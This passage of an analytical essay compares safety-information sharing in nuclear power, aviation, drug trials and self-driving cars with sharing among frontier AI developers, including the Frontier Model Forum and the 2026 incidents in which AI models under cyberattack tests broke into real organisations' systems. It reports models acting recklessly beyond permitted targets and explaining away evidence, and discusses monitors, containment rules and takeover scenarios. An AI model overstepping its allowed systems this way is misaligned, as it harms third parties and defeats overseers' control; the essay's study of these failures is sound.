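In 2016 Prozesky, WANO's chief executive, said that every station had had a peer review within the required time and that members were reporting more events. Both claims are WANO's own, but members can easily check the first, which is a clear improvement on 2011. He was more cautious about accidents, saying only that WANO would have "a better chance" of noticing problems like Fukushima's.

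Companies cannot share information about events that their own staff hide from them. Felgate's later talk *Post Fukushima WANO* describes a station manager who concealed an event from both the regulator and the company's head office. The reactor's cooling water had heated up from 37°C to about 58°C.

WANO's history suggests that a common fate can be enough to make firms join an exchange but not enough to make all of them contribute. Every commercial operator in the world became a member, and some then took the benefits without filing reports, much as the theory of free riding predicts. Weak sanctions may be only part of the reason WANO did worse than INPO. INPO has about four employees for each American reactor, several times WANO's ratio even after WANO's 2011 reforms, and WANO has to work across many languages and regulators. Those reforms changed staffing, scoring and sanctions together,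 so it is unclear which change contributed most to the later improvement.

Some operators have accepted stronger sanctions voluntarily. INPO runs WANO's Atlanta centre, whose members include companies in Canada, Mexico, Romania and the United Arab Emirates. According to the section of the NRC's report that INPO wrote, these foreign members have agreed to follow INPO's policy on dealing with poor performers.

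### Protection from punishment

Protection matters most when people report their own mistakes. Pilots trusted NASA, but not the FAA, with their names, and American Airlines' reporting programme lapsed in a dispute over discipline.

Staff seem to worry much less about a lawsuit against their employer. Airline employees still file large numbers of safety reports, although a judge allowed plaintiffs suing Comair to obtain that airline's reports in 2008.

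Drug companies kept registering trials because they wanted to publish in leading journals, not because they were protected. GSK's registry helped an outside cardiologist find a risk of heart attacks from one of its best-known drugs, and nothing shielded the company from the consequences. Protection was also not enough at WANO, which kept its members' reports confidential but still received none from some reactors.

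Confidentiality also does nothing about competitive leakage, which matters little to nuclear operators and airlines but a great deal to self-driving car companies.

### Why self-driving car companies keep crash data

Self-driving cars from different companies face the same hazards on the same streets. One research scientist told Sandhaus and colleagues that it was "crazy" how many of them drove around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. Yet no interviewee reported using another organisation's crash data to design cars.

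The twelve video interviews lasted 50 to 90 minutes each. The researchers asked how people worked with records of crashes and near-crashes, what they thought of sharing them, and what they would like to change. Six interviewees worked for carmakers or a traditional supplier, and six worked on specialised self-driving technology, including one university professor. Two researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped them into themes, without starting from a fixed theory.

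The interviewees objected to sharing crash data mainly because the data reveal how a company designs its cars and where they fail. They also worried about liability. Many dangerous moments involve a driver doing something illegal, such as using a phone at the wheel. If companies shared those recordings, drivers might refuse to let them collect any more.

Preparing the data strengthened the interviewees' belief that it belonged to their companies. They accepted that road safety was a public good, but their teams had spent a long time identifying dangerous moments and working out what made them dangerous. One called data "the new gold", because the first company to solve a problem can be the first to sell the solution. Companies also kept data they had no use for yet, in case it proved valuable. Sharing could be political even between teams in the same company.

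The interviewees did not consider the cost of storing data a serious obstacle, and the study suggests that privacy may sometimes be an excuse for not sharing. But most of the interviewees were engineers and researchers, and none was a company lawyer. They work with design secrets every day but rarely deal with lawsuits, so the study may underestimate how much legal exposure matters to the people who decide what a company releases.

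Self-driving car companies share a common fate less than nuclear operators do. When Cruise cut its fleet in 2023, its competitor Waymo kept operating, whereas Fukushima led Germany to give up nuclear power. The cars also differ more than reactors or airliners do. Two airlines that fly the same Boeing can discuss a bad landing without revealing how either makes its money, but a self-driving car's ability to avoid a crash is a large part of what the company is trying to sell.

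Self-driving car companies have to report some collisions to the authorities. But public datasets often leave out the exact time of the crash and the car's speed, so engineers at other companies can learn little from them. Drug companies also had valuable secrets, and they disclosed their trial designs only when journal editors and then Congress demanded specific details. Nobody has made a comparable demand of self-driving car companies.

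Some of the study's proposals would let companies share voluntarily while revealing less to competitors. Several companies could train a common model, each using its own recordings without sharing them. They could also contribute dangerous scenarios to a shared simulator, where others could test their cars without seeing how the contributor's car had performed. Several interviewees were more willing to share limited data with universities, because it would improve their company's reputation and reveal less to competitors. These ideas are sensible, but companies could still withhold their most useful data.

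### The cost of staying silent

Trial registration is the clearest evidence that penalties matter. Sponsors often ignored the 1997 law, which included no means of enforcement, but they registered thousands of trials around the journals' 2005 deadlines.

The penalties for failing to report results were much larger on paper, but the FDA did not impose them, whereas a journal editor could reject an article without going to court. Sponsors seem to have cared more about whether anyone would impose a penalty than about its size.

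The power to punish companies that fail to share safety information therefore need not belong to a government. INPO relies on chief executives and an insurer. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, gave five reasons for its success: the involvement of chief executives, a focus on safety alone, the industry's support, accountability and independence. Under accountability he included insurance rates and pressure from the industry. He counted independence from the regulator as a strength and did not list the NRC's power to close a plant. But that power seems important, since in the Peach Bottom case the company's leaders resigned only after the NRC had shut the plant.

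Pilots face no penalty for not reporting to NASA, so the threat of punishment does not directly explain why they report. The FAA's enforcement power encourages reporting indirectly, because its waiver is valuable only if the FAA could otherwise suspend a pilot's licence for the mistake. If the FAA stopped enforcing its rules, pilots would have less to fear from reporting, but the waiver would no longer give them much reason to do it.

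The threat of punishment explains the airlines' data pool even less well, because more than 220 operators joined without one. The FAA paid for the pool, and the recordings revealed few secrets. Members could compare themselves with an industry average, and a modest benefit like that may be enough when they give up so little by sharing.

Even when an outside power can punish companies for withholding safety data, there may be nobody who can punish the regulator for failing to act on it. For example, no penalty for withholding data would have made the FAA move the helicopter route near Reagan National Airport.

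### How much six cases can prove

The six cases come from only three industries and are not independent. INPO runs two of them, the FAA pays for two, and the same antidepressant scandal led to the other two. If some other feature of an industry made sharing easier, such as the American utilities' local monopolies in 1979, it probably affected both of that industry's cases.

These three cases are also well known because the sharing lasted. Suppose 30 industries suffer a serious crisis and three go on to build a lasting exchange. Someone who studies only those three will find a crisis before every success and may conclude that crises lead to sharing, although the other 27 had crises and built no lasting exchange. The same mistake is possible with common fate or any other explanation, and it is a particular danger for anyone looking for precedents to guide AI developers.

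Failed attempts usually leave fewer records, but a few are documented in these industries, including the FAA's early near-miss scheme and the British drug industry's registry. WANO and the self-driving car companies provide two contrasts. Nobody has counted how many industries tried to share safety information and gave up, so these cases do not show how likely such an attempt is to succeed.

The most reliable comparisons are those in which little else changed. NASA replaced the FAA as custodian while the immunity stayed almost the same, and trial registrations jumped around the journals' deadline. These two comparisons provide better evidence about custodians and penalties than any of the cases does about common fate, because common fate hardly changes within an industry.

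An exchange can also last for decades without making anyone much safer. A typical American reactor produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at constant full power in the early 1980s, and 91% by 2010. INPO's chief executive told the Deepwater Horizon commission that self-regulation had been "one driving factor" in the industry's improvement, and Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that credited INPO with fewer unexpected shutdowns. But the NRC regulated the same plants throughout, which may also explain the improvement. Similarly, better warning systems were making airliners safer when airlines began to pool their data.

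Safety improvements may also help sharing last, even when sharing didn't cause them. As an industry becomes safer, its companies have fewer embarrassing events to report, so they have less reason to avoid sharing.

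## What frontier AI developers share now

The largest frontier AI developers have had a private agreement to exchange safety information since March 2025. But in July 2026, one developer's disclosure in a public blog post led another to find serious problems in its own records.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, all six companies signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information.

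| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety or security | "Jailbreaks", which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards; tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Who the attackers are and what routes they use |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Helping to make biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; acting without human direction |

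A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so reporting it can help other developers, as a nuclear operator's report of a faulty valve can help other plants that use the same valve. Information about capabilities is more sensitive, because a company that reports a dangerous ability in an unreleased model also tells its competitors how advanced the model is.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use what they learn only for listed purposes. The Forum set out nine in May 2026: detecting threats, training models to close known safety gaps, planning for incidents, testing models, strengthening safeguards, safety research, writing internal safety policies, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in a company's own systems. INPO's members make a similar promise not to exploit one another's reports, but a utility gains little by breaking it. An AI company that learns what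 a competitor's model can do may find it hard to ignore that knowledge when planning its own research, even if it means to keep the promise.

A company could use a competitor's warning to delay its own model, since the list includes internal safety policies, but it does not include an agreement between the two companies to delay.

The Forum says it has built legal and technical arrangements that protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not published them or the agreement itself. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that companies needed clear guidance on what they could share under antitrust and export control law. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) also asked when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to the government, an issue that INPO and the NRC had litigated.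 These requests suggest that the members' lawyers still see some risk.

### What members have exchanged

Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum had arranged for researchers at other member companies to hear about jailbreaks Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse. In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. They had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. In May the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements".

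The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier developers that are not members, and to open more channels to governments. It also wants to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. Companies outside the Forum include xAI, which makes Grok, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, so some of the developers that might most need a warning do not get one through the Forum.

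Outsiders cannot check how well the exchange works. INPO and NASA both publish the number of reports they receive, but the Forum has given no figures. Outsiders also don't know how often a member has refused to share something, whether one company supplies most of the material, or what happens to a member that misuses it. The Forum has good reason to keep jailbreaks secret, but it could publish a count of them without helping an attacker.

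### Sharing evidence of copied models

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the three companies were using the Forum to help detect attempts to copy their models through adversarial distillation. In this practice, a company sends large numbers of questions to a competitor's model, against the competitor's terms of service, and trains its own model on the answers.

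Meserole argued for stopping this on safety grounds. The copy gains the original's abilities but not its safeguards, and if its developer releases it openly, criminals can use it without anyone blocking them. He also argued that foreign governments could use copied models to attack the United States. Both dangers are plausible, but the companies also have a commercial interest in stopping the copying, because a cheap copy takes their customers.

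Commercial interest is enough to explain the cooperation, even if the companies sincerely believe the safety argument. If a Chinese company copied an American model and added excellent safeguards, much of the danger to the public would disappear, but the American companies would lose just as many sales and would probably still want to stop the copying. It is unclear whether the exchange takes place under the 2025 agreement, which limits members to safety and security uses.

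Competitors can easily share evidence of copying because a list of suspicious accounts reveals little about how a model works, and the same copier may be targeting all three companies. The exchange shows that they can cooperate quickly against a common opponent, which is much easier than telling one another about their own failures. Less copying might also give the American companies more time to slow down without losing their lead, but it doesn't commit them to slowing down.

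### Tests of each other's models, and published documents

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3. Each company relaxed some safeguards for the other's testers.

OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in tests designed to catch false statements. Its own reasoning models answered more often but also made more mistakes. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse. A company that tested only its own models might overlook such differences.

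This resembled INPO's peer reviews, but the testers could only send prompts to models already on sale. They did not see how the other company trained its models or ran its safety work, so the exchange leaked few secrets. Neither company had to act on the results or repeat the exercise. Relations were also strained. Anthropic had just cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms, although it said OpenAI could still use Claude for safety tests.

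Developers share more through system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe its abilities and how it behaved in tests. Competitors, regulators and journalists can all read them. But a developer can report only what it finds in its tests. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that its system cards had described milder forms of the behaviour behind that year's security incidents, but that its testing had not shown how severe the problem was.

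Many developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and control severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scoring involves judgment, but the gap suggests that companies do not readily copy one another's good safety commitments, even when these are public.

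### What the law requires developers to report

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law that requires large AI developers to report serious incidents to a public authority.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main triggers | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, or after its developer loses control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | Similar to California's | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights |
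| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
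| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | In force since August 2025; the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 |

California also makes large developers publish their safety frameworks, and the European code requires its signatories to give theirs to the AI Office. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, so the code's deadlines do not bind it, although the AI Act does.

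These laws mostly cover harm that has already happened, whereas much of aviation's reporting concerns near misses. The Frontier Model Forum, which takes no part in mandatory reporting, argues that voluntary sharing suits near misses better because too broad a legal duty would give regulators more reports than they could handle. The argument is reasonable, but it leaves the Forum's own exchange as the main private channel for near misses, and outsiders cannot tell how many it handles.

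Developers also learn little from the reports their competitors make to governments. California exempts the reports it receives from public records requests, and from 2027 it must publish a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies. The summary could reveal a trend, but it would come too late to help a developer with the same fault as a competitor.

### The 2026 testing incidents

In 2026 several developers disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during security tests. These tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, so that the developer knows what safeguards the model needs. They normally take place in a closed environment with invented targets, and the developer turns off some safeguards to see the model's full abilities.

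| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An Anthropic model enters outside systems, which the company discovers only in August |
| April | The earliest of three further Anthropic incidents takes place |
| May | Google's Gemini models enter three companies' systems |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI models break into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent, without knowing whose it is |
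| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to connect its models with the intrusion, and it tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its own records and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its outside testing company, Irregular, and the affected organisations it can reach |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| End of July | Google learns of the May incidents |
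| 4 August | The UK's AI Security Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions in its tests; OpenAI also reports a separate incident at an outside tester |
| 5 August | Meta confirms that one of its models entered another company's systems |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports the January incident and revises its explanation of the others |
| Mid-September | Google confirms the May incidents after a newspaper reports them |

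OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent about its role in the Hugging Face breach. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Investigators were already looking into it when OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role, though OpenAI did so within two days of the alert.

Anthropic had more of a choice about whether to publish. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, found the incidents within two days and published them six days later. Nobody was hurt, so most of California's reporting triggers did not apply. Anthropic also used the post to compare itself favourably with OpenAI, listing differences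 between their cases. Even so, a company that wanted only to protect its reputation could have told the affected organisations and published nothing.

Meta confirmed its incident less than a week later, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The British institute's case differed because the institute had deliberately given the models internet access. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (EDRM, 2026) reports that the institute found no resulting harm, and dates OpenAI's report of the separate incident to 4 August.

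Google waited much longer. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the company learned of the incidents at the end of July and did not think it had to disclose them publicly. It confirmed them about seven weeks later, after a Wall Street Journal report. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini took no information from the systems it entered, which makes Google's decision not to disclose the incidents easier to defend. But competitors that had not checked their own tests would have benefited from knowing that a third or fourth developer had the same problem.

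### Did one disclosure lead to another?

Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records. The search began two days after the disclosure, and Anthropic urged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

The evidence about Meta and Google is weaker. Irregular ran the tests involved in the incidents at Meta, Google and Anthropic. Google learned of its incidents within days of Anthropic notifying Irregular, so Irregular probably checked its other customers' tests and told them what it found. Meta may have learned of its incidents the same way. Neither company is known to have started a search because of a competitor's announcement.

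Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all the disclosures that followed Anthropic's concern one underlying issue, that this issue came from a single test scenario, and that Irregular had fixed it before 30 July. Anthropic, however, described three different scenarios in its first three incidents. The accounts may be compatible if Irregular means that one faulty set-up affected several exercises, but an outsider cannot tell. Irregular has a commercial reason to play down the problem, and its customers have a commercial reason to blame Irregular. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), the developers attributed the incidents to a "misconfiguration" involving the firm.

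A supplier that works for several competitors can spot a problem they share, as Babcock & Wilcox could have done for its reactor customers before Three Mile Island. Irregular, which also had customers to keep, delayed its public report until those developers had made their own statements. This was courteous to them, but the public had to rely on each developer's willingness to speak.

### Private warnings

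Several warnings were private. OpenAI told Hugging Face a day before its announcement, Anthropic told Irregular and the affected organisations three days before its own, and someone told Google. The recipients were victims, a supplier and a customer, and no developer is known to have privately warned a competitor before going public.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, whose information-sharing agreement covers cyberattack abilities and models that act without human direction. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July and Anthropic's of 30 July do not mention the Forum. Members may have shared information through it without saying so, but Anthropic credits OpenAI's public disclosure with prompting its search, so any earlier private warning does not seem to have been the reason for it.

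OpenAI could have given a warning earlier. According to its technical report, an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access in May. A security alert followed in late June, but staff decided not to stop the test. In early July the company found that models had taken control of some internal software. It reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed testing the next day, before the leaders responsible for handling incidents understood what the models had been doing. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

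If OpenAI had privately warned other developers on 6 July, Anthropic might have started its search about two weeks sooner. The warning would have come too late to prevent the incidents between January and May. OpenAI could not have explained much at that point, but INPO's prompt reports are also tentative. Like the NRC before Three Mile Island, OpenAI had seen signs of danger but had not warned others.

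### What competitors could learn from the disclosures

Anthropic disclosed the incidents quickly, but its first explanation was partly wrong. On 30 July it described them as closer to operational failures than model failures, and it thought the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By 9 September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the systems were real. A competitor that read only the July post might have fixed its test environments without changing its models.

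The searches also took a lot of work. Anthropic's first search missed some relevant records, which the company discovered while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found no further incidents of similar severity. A small developer might not have the staff or computing power to check as thoroughly, even if it took the warning seriously.

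Anthropic also used OpenAI's disclosure to improve its own tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic thanks OpenAI for publishing details that helped it build simulated versions of the Hugging Face incident. In a separate simulation based on one of its own incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. It also released a record of the model's actions in the original incident so that other developers could study it.

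Anthropic then asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules. Testers should check that the test environment is closed before each test, tell the model exactly which systems it may attack, and have a monitor that stops the model if it goes beyond those systems. Testers that also work for other developers may adopt these rules for all their clients, so Anthropic's competitors could benefit without agreeing to anything.

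Both companies slowed some of their work. OpenAI stopped training the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic halted its cyberattack tests and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. It did so after OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its own records and it found incidents there, so a competitor's warning can indirectly lead a developer to slow down. But each company chose what to pause and when to resume, and neither made its decision depend on what the other did. On 31 August Anthropic said it wanted the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development "as soon as possible".

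## Where the comparison with frontier AI fails

A nuclear utility that reports a stuck valve reveals almost nothing of commercial value, but an AI developer that reports a dangerous ability in an unreleased model also tells its competitors that such a model is possible. They may respond by spending more on the same research.

### What a warning reveals

A safety finding can also reveal a developer's methods. If a developer explains that a certain kind of training taught its model to deceive testers, competitors learn that it uses that training and may wonder what else the training is useful for.

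Safety cooperation in nuclear power has also risked exposing each side's sensitive information, though not when it concerned simple parts such as valves. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. One of them, by Ding, examines American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Because of this risk, sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust.

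In the earlier example of the sharing rule, the gain was $1 million and a promise of confidentiality was enough to make sharing worthwhile. Now suppose an AI developer has a lead over its competitors worth $2 billion, and sharing a finding carries a 1% chance of losing it:

expected cost of leakage = 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million

The developer does not share the report even if writing it costs nothing and no court or journalist will ever see it. It would share the report for a gain of $1 million only if the chance of losing its lead were below 1 in 2,000.

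Sharing could be worthwhile if a competitor's accident would cost the developer more. If the report still cuts the yearly chance of that accident by 0.1 percentage points, sharing breaks even at a cost of $20 billion. That was about 7% of OpenAI's value in March 2025, when investors valued the company at $300 billion, and an accident that turned governments against AI could easily cost more. But high valuations also make a lead over competitors worth more, so a real company could gain or lose by sharing.

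Developers can also leave the sensitive parts out of what they share. To search its own records in July 2026, Anthropic needed to know that OpenAI's models had got out of a test, but not how OpenAI had trained them. This does not work when the danger is the ability itself, because describing the danger would reveal the ability.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that safety is often hard to separate from product quality. A company that stopped its models from inventing facts would gain a substantial advantage, so it would have good reason to keep its method secret. Customers do not pay extra for protection against rare catastrophes, so a developer loses fewer sales by sharing methods of preventing them. But the article argues that companies also underinvest in this research for the same reason, which leaves them with less to share.

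### Competition for the lead

American utilities had local monopolies when they set up INPO, whereas AI developers sell similar services to the same customers. AI executives may expect the leader to win most of the market. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, many industry leaders also seem to believe that whoever wins the race will help decide humanity's future. Start-ups worry that investors will abandon them if they fall behind, which is a much more immediate threat than a rare accident.

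A lead may become more valuable as AI does more of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, although they cannot yet design their own successors unaided. If each new model cut the time needed to build the next by a quarter, from 12 months to 9 and then to just under 7, a three-month lead would go from 25% to 44% of the time needed to build a model.

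So far, though, no company has kept its lead for long. In 2025 *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* called OpenAI the star of the AI boom, and investors valued it about five times as highly as Anthropic. By September 2026, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* described Anthropic as the company winning the race. Secrecy may not protect a lead for long either. Hatz cites a study by Ord, who concluded from Soviet spying on the American atomic bomb project that important AI ideas would leak even under wartime security. A developer that withholds a warning may therefore be protecting an advantage it would soon lose anyway. But executives act on what they expect, and many still seem to expect one company to win.

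Airlines compete for the same passengers but still share safety data, partly because passengers expect flights to be safe. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested judging AI companies by the same standard as airlines, which succeed by running on time and not crashing. He told Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, that people tolerate significant AI failures but not airline crashes. If customers became less tolerant of AI failures, being first would matter less.

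### Failures without agreed definitions

Engineers can agree that a valve has stuck, but when an AI model breaks into a real company's systems during a hacking test, they may disagree about whether it followed, misunderstood or ignored its instructions. Anthropic changed its explanation of its 2026 incidents within six weeks. Two developers could therefore search identical records and report very different numbers of incidents.

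Lessons about AI may also go out of date sooner. A warning about a relief valve is useful for as long as plants use that valve, which can be decades, but a developer may replace an AI model within months. Hatz found that researchers consistently mention the speed of AI progress as a limit on comparisons with nuclear technology.

Developers could settle some definitions by deciding in advance which types of event they will report, as Ortega, another of the researchers Hatz reviews, recommends. But definitions matter less for warnings than for statistics. NASA has found hazards in pilots' accounts for 50 years, though it cannot calculate an accident rate from them.

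Some faults also outlast the model in which they first appear. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, two newer models still took severely harmful actions, though less often than the original model. The lesson from that incident therefore still applied to them. An accidental internet connection in a test environment is dangerous whichever model is being tested.

### An accident too large to learn from

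INPO and NASA's reporting system both followed disasters that their industries survived. The first major AI accident could be much worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. These are personal judgments, and other experts would give very different figures, but nobody could learn from an accident that caused human extinction.

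Developers can still learn from near misses, as nuclear operators could have learned from Davis-Besse's stuck valve before Three Mile Island. The Hugging Face break-in did little damage, but Amodei thinks more capable models that were equally misaligned could have caused a catastrophe. He wants every frontier developer to act as if the incident had happened to it.

The nuclear industry, however, failed to learn from its near miss at Davis-Besse and set up INPO only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. AI developers would have to take small incidents as seriously as the utilities took that accident. Even then, they could use near misses to anticipate only accidents with similar causes, and a model with a new ability may fail in a way that no earlier model could.

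### Whether AI developers share a fate

Bhardwaj writes in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, an October 2026 opinion article, that the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another". The phrase echoes the title of Rees's book on nuclear power. But Bhardwaj also writes that if one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow. This pressure gives AI companies a reason to copy a reckless competitor, whereas nuclear operators had a reason to restrain one.

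*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* makes a case closer to Rees's. It argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island could damage the whole industry's reputation and, at worst, cause an "AI winter" in which the industry shrinks severely. After the real accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out. Other nuclear operators pressed them to settle, and they did. The article describes the Frontier Model Forum as a possible beginning of such cooperation, but one with a very long way to go before it resembles INPO.

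One AI developer's trouble may benefit its competitors. Suppose an accident costs a developer $10 billion of business and half of it goes to a competitor. The competitor still gains overall unless public distrust and new regulation cost it more than $5 billion. Government action can also affect only one company. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Customers who lost access had a reason to try another company's model.

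AI developers seem to share more of a common fate in politics. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that by September 2026 members of Congress were demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Such a ban would affect careful and careless developers alike. A developer therefore has good reason to help prevent a competitor's catastrophe, but little reason to help fix a minor fault that brings it the competitor's customers.

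### Rivals outside any common regulator

The NRC can close any American nuclear plant, but no authority has similar power over both American and Chinese AI developers. Even the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 has only American signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). If these companies share a warning only among themselves, developers elsewhere may repeat the mistake it describes, but sharing it more widely may help a competitor that nobody can punish for misusing it.

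WANO shows that companies can share safety information across a political divide without a common regulator. But its Soviet and American members did not compete for customers, and some operators still sent no reports.

A narrower channel might be more realistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A government could use it to warn of a runaway AI system without explaining how the system was built.

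### Where AI has the advantage

Sharing should be easier to organise in AI because so few companies are involved. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, whereas INPO has 22 and the airlines' data pool has more than 220. In a group of six, the others would soon notice a member that never contributed. But being small helps less if the most reckless developer is outside the group.

AI failures are also easier to study. A developer can run identical copies of a model through the same situation as often as it can afford, whereas investigators cannot repeat a plane crash with the same crew. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 1,000, a developer that tries 5,000 independent runs has less than a 1% chance of missing the problem. The developer also knows how many runs it made, so it can calculate a failure rate, which NASA cannot do from pilots' reports. That rate will be misleading if the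 test does not resemble real use.

Remedies can spread quickly too. Davis-Besse's managers put off physical work on the reactor for years, but a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for every user at once. It cannot, however, recall copies that people have already downloaded. Every copy of a model also has the same faults, so if a developer is slow to act, the same failure may occur in millions of places.

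### From sharing failures to slowing down together

Competitors in the six older systems were never asked to hold back together. Nuclear operators and airlines share accounts of what went wrong but not their business plans. Drug registries reveal more about plans, but each company decides for itself whether to stop because of a rival's failure.

An agreement to slow down would need a different kind of information, because each developer would want to know how fast the others were moving. Only some safety information reveals this.

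| What a developer shares | What a competitor learns about its pace |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak, or a fault in a test environment | Almost nothing |
| An incident involving an unreleased model | That the model exists, and roughly what it can do |
| Results of tests for dangerous abilities | How far ahead or behind the developer is |
| How much of its research AI systems carry out | Whether its progress is likely to speed up |
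| Training schedules and computing power | When its next model is likely to arrive |
| A decision to pause, and for how long | How much time there is to catch up |

The Forum's published categories cover much of the first three rows and none of the last three.

Knowing how close a competitor is could slow a race or speed it up. Suppose a developer wants to spend three more months on safety but fears that its nearest competitor is only two months behind. If shared test results show a gap of six months, the developer can finish the work and stay ahead, but if they show a gap of one month, it has even more reason to hurry. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. In the same model, investment in safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages companies to release less mature systems sooner.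 Since the lead in AI has already passed from one developer to another, disclosing progress without an agreement to slow down could easily make things worse.

Reports of failures could also help by making developers less eager to race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described their problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although both would do better if they both cooperated. The invented scores below show how good each outcome is for one of two developers, before and after it learns of a serious failure.

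| Outcome | Score before the warning | Score after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 3 |
| It races while its competitor slows down | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It slows down while its competitor races | 0 | 0 |

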